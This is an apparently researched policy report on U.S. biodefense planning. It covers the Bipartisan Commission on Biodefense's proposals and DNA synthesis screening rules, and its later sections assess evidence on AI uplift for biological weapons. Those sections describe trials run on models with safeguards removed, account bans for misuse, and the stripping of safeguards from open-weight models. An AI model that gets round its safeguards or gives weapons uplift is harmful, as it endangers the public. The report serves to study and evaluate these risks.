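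George also wanted to overhaul the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In her view, the list matters less each year because advances in biology could let someone make a harmless, unlisted microbe dangerous. She urged policymakers to consider rules based on what an organism can do, not only on its name.

George told the subcommittee that pandemics could arise from laboratory accidents, but she took no position on the origin of COVID-19. She also did not say that the commission refused to judge the question. Her silence suited her purpose, because she was asking members of both parties to support a system for investigating any outbreak, and a verdict on COVID-19 could easily have divided them.

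### The Athena Agenda

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published *The Athena Agenda* in April 2022 to give instructions for carrying out the Apollo proposal. The report names the departments responsible for each recommendation and often gives a deadline. For example, the White House would finish a biodefense science and technology strategy within 180 days, and HHS would have a national public health data system running within three years of a new law. Congress would provide at least $10 billion a year on top of existing biodefense spending. The report also makes recommendations on government itself, including a plan for the Postal Service to deliver tests and treatments within 48 hours of an emergency declaration.

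In September 2021 the Biden administration published the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan, which covered many of the same technologies and requested $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense praised the plan but continued to ask for the full $100 billion.

Congress provided some of the money, mostly through emergency laws passed during the pandemic. The CARES Act of 2020, which predates the Apollo report, gave the CDC $500 million to modernize health data. The American Rescue Plan of 2021 added $1.7 billion for sequencing and the first funding for a CDC forecasting center, which opened that August and resembles the one the commission had proposed in January. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $88 million in 2020 and 2021 on ways to produce medical countermeasures within 60 days.

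These projects fall short of the Apollo program the commission wanted, which would have had steady new funding under one manager. They were separate efforts, and several had begun before the commission's report. In February 2023 George was still asking Congress to write the forecasting center into law. The Republic of Agora (2026) notes that every administration since 1996 has published a plan against biological threats, but none of the plans has been fully funded or carried out. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI as a sixteenth priority, with fewer than four years left before the original deadline.

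### The AI Action Plan

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says that the White House took up recommendations from *The Athena Agenda* in its 2025 plan for artificial intelligence, but does not say which ones. The likeliest candidate is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers want and who they are. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on investing in biosecurity, and its screening provision is close to what the commission had requested three years earlier:

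| | *The Athena Agenda*, 2022 | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies check | The DNA sequence and the customer | The DNA sequence and the customer |
| Who has to use such companies | Recipients of federal grants related to synthetic DNA and RNA | Federally funded researchers |
| How to make it binding | Congress amends five laws | Enforcement mechanisms in place of voluntary promises |
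| OSTP's role | Write an updated screening framework | Bring government and industry together |

The texts closely match in substance, but the White House could have taken the idea from elsewhere. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes the provision as one of the center's main recommendations. It also traces parts of the wording to a May 2025 executive order on biological research, which revived a funding rule from an earlier order on AI. In 2022, the commission did not claim to have invented the idea, and it cited bills in California and Maryland as examples to build on. It was probably one of several groups that kept promoting the proposal.

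The adoption is also incomplete. NTI (2025), the nonprofit where George once made grants, read the plan as a rejection of voluntary screening and urged Congress to require screening by law. The May 2025 order had told OSTP to revise or replace the government's screening framework within 90 days. Almost a year after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service could not determine in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) whether OSTP had done so. A Senate bill on synthesis security was still pending.

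### Cost, feasibility and public health

An extra $10 billion a year would nearly double what the government spent on biodefense in fiscal year 2022. The commission defends the expense by pointing out that COVID-19 may cost the United States more than $16 trillion. If so, cutting the cost of one such pandemic by 1 percent would more than pay for the whole program. This is a good argument for spending more on prevention, but it would justify almost any program with a small chance of working, so it does not show that these fifteen technologies are a better use of the money than, say, more staff for local health departments.

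The deadline is harder to defend. In a 2022 report, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense promised to end the threat of pandemics "within the next 10 years," which moves the date past 2030, although other passages in the report give the end of the decade. Some of the technologies may arrive in time, but BioWatch shows what can go wrong when the government buys an imperfect system quickly and expects to improve it later.

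A working group that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) launched in the fall of 2025 had the smaller goal of finding risks that the government could reduce quickly. According to CSIS's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, the group reviewed many biodefense studies and ranked practical, near-term measures. These measures are easier for Congress to fund than the Apollo Program, but they would probably not produce a handheld sequencer or a vaccine for every virus family.

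Even if all fifteen technologies worked, they would depend on ordinary public health services. Someone has to trace the contacts of a person who tests positive at home, and a vaccine developed in 100 days protects only those who agree to take it. The commission wrote in 2021 that technology is "only one part" of ending pandemics. Its first recommendation was to adopt the 2015 Blueprint, of which the government had finished very little, in full, including the measures to strengthen public health. *The Athena Agenda* attributes some of the public's distrust during COVID-19 to confusing official guidance, and calls for a strategy to communicate better.

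## How AI changes biological risk, and what George and the commission propose

George's recorded statements on AI are brief and mostly hopeful. When the commission made AI the sixteenth priority of its Apollo Program in July 2026, she called this "an incredibly exciting time for society" and urged the country to seize each new opportunity for defense. She mentioned no danger from AI in the comment quoted in HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*. Co-chair Shalala warned that without investment and clear policy, AI "could benefit the attacker before it benefits the defender," and co-chair Ridge warned that the federal government was "simply not equipped" for such rapid change.

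In January 2026, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, George had also been hopeful about AI. *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (Levy, 2026) reports that she recognized AI's potential for advances in biology. She worried instead about the deep cuts to science, which she believed would leave the world less able to respond to health emergencies.

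George had no announced speaking role at the commission's meeting on AI on June 4, 2026. The Atlantic Council listed eleven experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but no serving federal official. The first panel covered how AI might help someone with malicious intent make a weapon, and what the companies' own tests had found. Later panels discussed the attackers, defenses beyond DNA screening, and whether outside evaluators can see enough of what AI models can do. The policy brief that followed is the commission's position, not a personal statement by George.

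### The commission's argument

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the July update to the Apollo Program, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now give useful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen, which spreads expertise to people who lack it. It also says that biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data, can design molecules that never existed in nature, widening the range of what a skilled person could make. It adds that defenders can use the same systems to notice unusual patterns of disease, design vaccines and drugs faster, and judge whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate.

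Some of the evidence comes from interested parties. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense supports its claim that AI models built for biology can handle surveillance data faster and more cheaply than any earlier method with two OpenAI announcements about OpenAI's own products. For its claim that the country has "woefully underinvested" in evaluating AI's biological risks, it cites its own June meeting and a 2020 paper that its research director, John O'Brien, wrote with Cassidy Nelson. Both claims may be true, but an independent comparison would support them better.

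### Better plans and laboratory work

The commission's main evidence of danger concerns uplift, the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with help from an AI system. It writes that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds produced "significantly stronger" plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model, and says "that gap closed" within months as new models appeared. It cites no source for either claim, and the second is unclear. If the gap is between people with and without AI, closing it would mean that AI had stopped helping. The commission may mean the gap between beginners and experts.

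The description best fits a series of trials by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon in a hypothetical scenario. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. AI for Less Suffering quotes Anthropic's finding that people who used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet group and made far fewer critical mistakes.

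The trials therefore support the commission's claim about plans, though the groups were small. They do not show that anyone could have carried out the plans. The Stack quotes Anthropic acknowledging that both Claude 4 models made critical errors "that would have prevented real-world success for many actors." Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic still released Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it called "precautionary and provisional."

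Averages in small trials can also mislead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which twenty novices had five hours to plan a hypothetical laboratory project with a dangerous virus. The ten who used Reflection's model, Beam, averaged 0.4 points, while the ten who used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 6.6. But seventeen of the twenty scored zero, so three people earned all the points. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it compares two models and does not measure uplift.

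When the commission calls for repeatable uplift trials, it cites the Virology Capabilities Test, a question-and-answer benchmark that measures what a model knows rather than what a person can do with its help. Models do very well on such questions. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

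The best test of laboratory work is a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers had turned off the models' safety filters.

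| Result | Internet plus AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Just nine people completed the core sequence, too few to show that AI was useless. AI users could have been anywhere from a quarter as likely to finish as the others to more than two and a half times as likely. They also got further at almost every intermediate step. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

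This result supports the view that practical skill is still the main barrier. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* also supports it, describing a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The commissioner Raj Panjabi (2026) agrees in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that the physical barriers remain, and points out that even if a model can write a protocol, a person still has to be able to carry it out.

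However, the 2025 trial may understate what newer models can do. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Bad advice therefore held the novices back, along with their lack of hands-on skill. Models from 2026 gave much better advice, but the reanalysis measured the quality of advice, so it cannot show how many novices would now succeed.

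A trial with novices also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from good advice or from a design tool. Even a large uplift would not translate directly into outbreaks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. That would still be a large increase in the risk of an event that could kill millions.

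### Where the proposals would act

The government's first chance to act comes before a developer releases a model. The commission wants secure facilities for testing leading AI models, including open-weight models and specialized biological ones. In July it wrote that no mandatory federal framework required developers to evaluate biological risk before release. This was still true on November 16, when the Congressional Research Service updated its review and found that Congress had passed no law giving agencies broad authority over AI. A White House policy from July 2026 covers laboratory work that would create certain dangerous organisms from computer designs, but it does not cover most purely computational research.

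In the autumn of 2026, leaders of some of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Panjabi objects that it leaves the companies largely free to design these safeguards and to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its files. But it is also less reliable for them, because evaluators test the model that the developer built, and users can later retrain it or remove its safeguards. Foreign developers may never submit their models to American tests. Comparing a new model to existing ones, as Reflection did with Kimi K3, is also a problem. If each developer needs to show only that its model is no more helpful than one already available, every capable release lowers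 the standard for the next.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse and banned the accounts. The Congressional Research Service adds that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not assert they meant any harm. The developer of an open-weight model would not have seen any of this activity. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense accepts that, for this reason, even well-built commercial safeguards are not enough.

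The commission also wants companies and the government to share information, as they do in cybersecurity. Developers need to know which biological threats to guard against, and officials can't understand advanced models without access to them. Sharing information would do little about developers abroad or people who modify a model at home. It would also need government staff with the time and expertise to take part, but the White House has cut its biosecurity staff.

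DNA suppliers can screen synthesis orders whichever AI model the customer used. The commission says that screening has become "increasingly insufficient" and cites *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), which found that screening software could miss some dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The commission doesn't mention that the software was then improved. It also treats the redesigned proteins as if they would work, although the Congressional Research Service cautions that someone has to make and test an AI design to know whether it does anything. The study is good evidence that screening needs regular testing and updates, as the commission recommends, but not that screening has failed.

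The White House replaced its 2024 screening framework on November 5, 2026, after the July update and fifteen months after the president's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with approved software, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must block jobs that the screening software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

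Screening is becoming mandatory for federally funded researchers. The policy does not cover private companies and individuals without federal money, and a later president could revise it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to write the standards and test the software, but may not get enough money for the work. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, describes several specialists' reactions. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who spoke at the commission's June meeting, welcomed the policy and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried that it applies only in the United States and does little about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own.

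The foreign gap may narrow without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market. This would work best if the rules covered every buyer, which only Congress can require. A Senate bill by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory for all suppliers with customers in the United States and subject them to audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI, a think tank. A House bill has been in committee since August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027. NTI wants them to combine the best parts of both bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

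Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, can also turn digital designs into biological material. The commission wants screening and monitoring there too. This could stop a customer who has no laboratory, but not a government with a weapons program or a scientist with their own laboratory.

If prevention fails, AI could help health officials notice an outbreak by combining data on people, animals, plants and the environment. This could work whichever AI model an attacker used, and even if there was no attacker. But it can begin only after people or animals fall sick or a pathogen shows up in the environment, and it depends on someone collecting the data. The cuts to public health that George criticizes could therefore weaken the commission's plans for AI.

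To help attribute attacks, the commission adds two requests to those it made in 2021. It wants software that can distinguish natural genetic sequences from those designed by AI, and it wants design tools to leave a watermark, a hidden signature that investigators could trace. Developers can build watermarking into tools they control, but people who download an open-weight tool may be able to remove it. The risk of being identified may also not deter attackers who expect to die or want credit for the attack.

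### Investment, triggers and incentives

Most of the commission's proposals are for investment. The July update contains no budget or deadlines and does not assign tasks to particular departments, although *The Athena Agenda* did so for many of the original fifteen priorities. The update also does not specify what test result would justify delaying a model's release.

Panjabi wants the government to decide such things in advance. He describes a night in 2023 when, while working at the White House, he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi advised him to wait, because his team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

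For AI, he proposes three triggers:

- Someone without advanced biological training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous biological work requires.

Panjabi's triggers are a useful addition to the commission's list, because officials need to know when to intervene as well as where to invest. The 2025 laboratory trial would probably not have set off the first or third trigger, but a repeat with newer models might. The triggers are still vague. Panjabi does not define a "substantial" reduction in experience, and the measures he attaches to the triggers (independent tests, watermarks and wider screening) are mainly ways to notice a danger. In the Cambodian case, officials also knew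 they would respond by briefing the president and committing billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments.

The board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, on which George sits, is more critical of the companies than the commission is. The Bulletin's *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) says that private companies have "few if any incentives" to put safety first, especially under the current administration. The commission heard from three large AI companies in June, and it emphasizes cooperation with industry instead.

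Events since January have complicated the board's claim. In June Anthropic proposed that governments require developers like itself to test their models, publish the findings and answer to a public agency. An open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening came out on the eve of the commission's meeting. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces it, and the commission's citation lists OpenAI's Sam Altman first among the signers. Screening mostly burdens DNA suppliers and their customers, whereas Anthropic's proposal would bind AI developers, so the proposal is better evidence that a company can see some benefit in regulation. But until Congress passes a law, a company that spends less on safety can still gain an advantage.

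The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also warns about mirror life, which the commission's July update does not discuss. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things generally use only one form of each. Some scientists have proposed building cells from the opposite forms. In late 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries concluded that such cells could plausibly escape immune defenses and natural predators, spread through most ecosystems and threaten all life on Earth. They urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that doing so would not be catastrophic. The Bulletin's board wants national rules and international agreements to prevent the creation of mirror life.

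The board's other proposals include stronger international controls on biological weapons and a return of American public health programs to at least their 2024 levels. The second is close to what George asked for in January. Gronvall's advice is similar. She considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.
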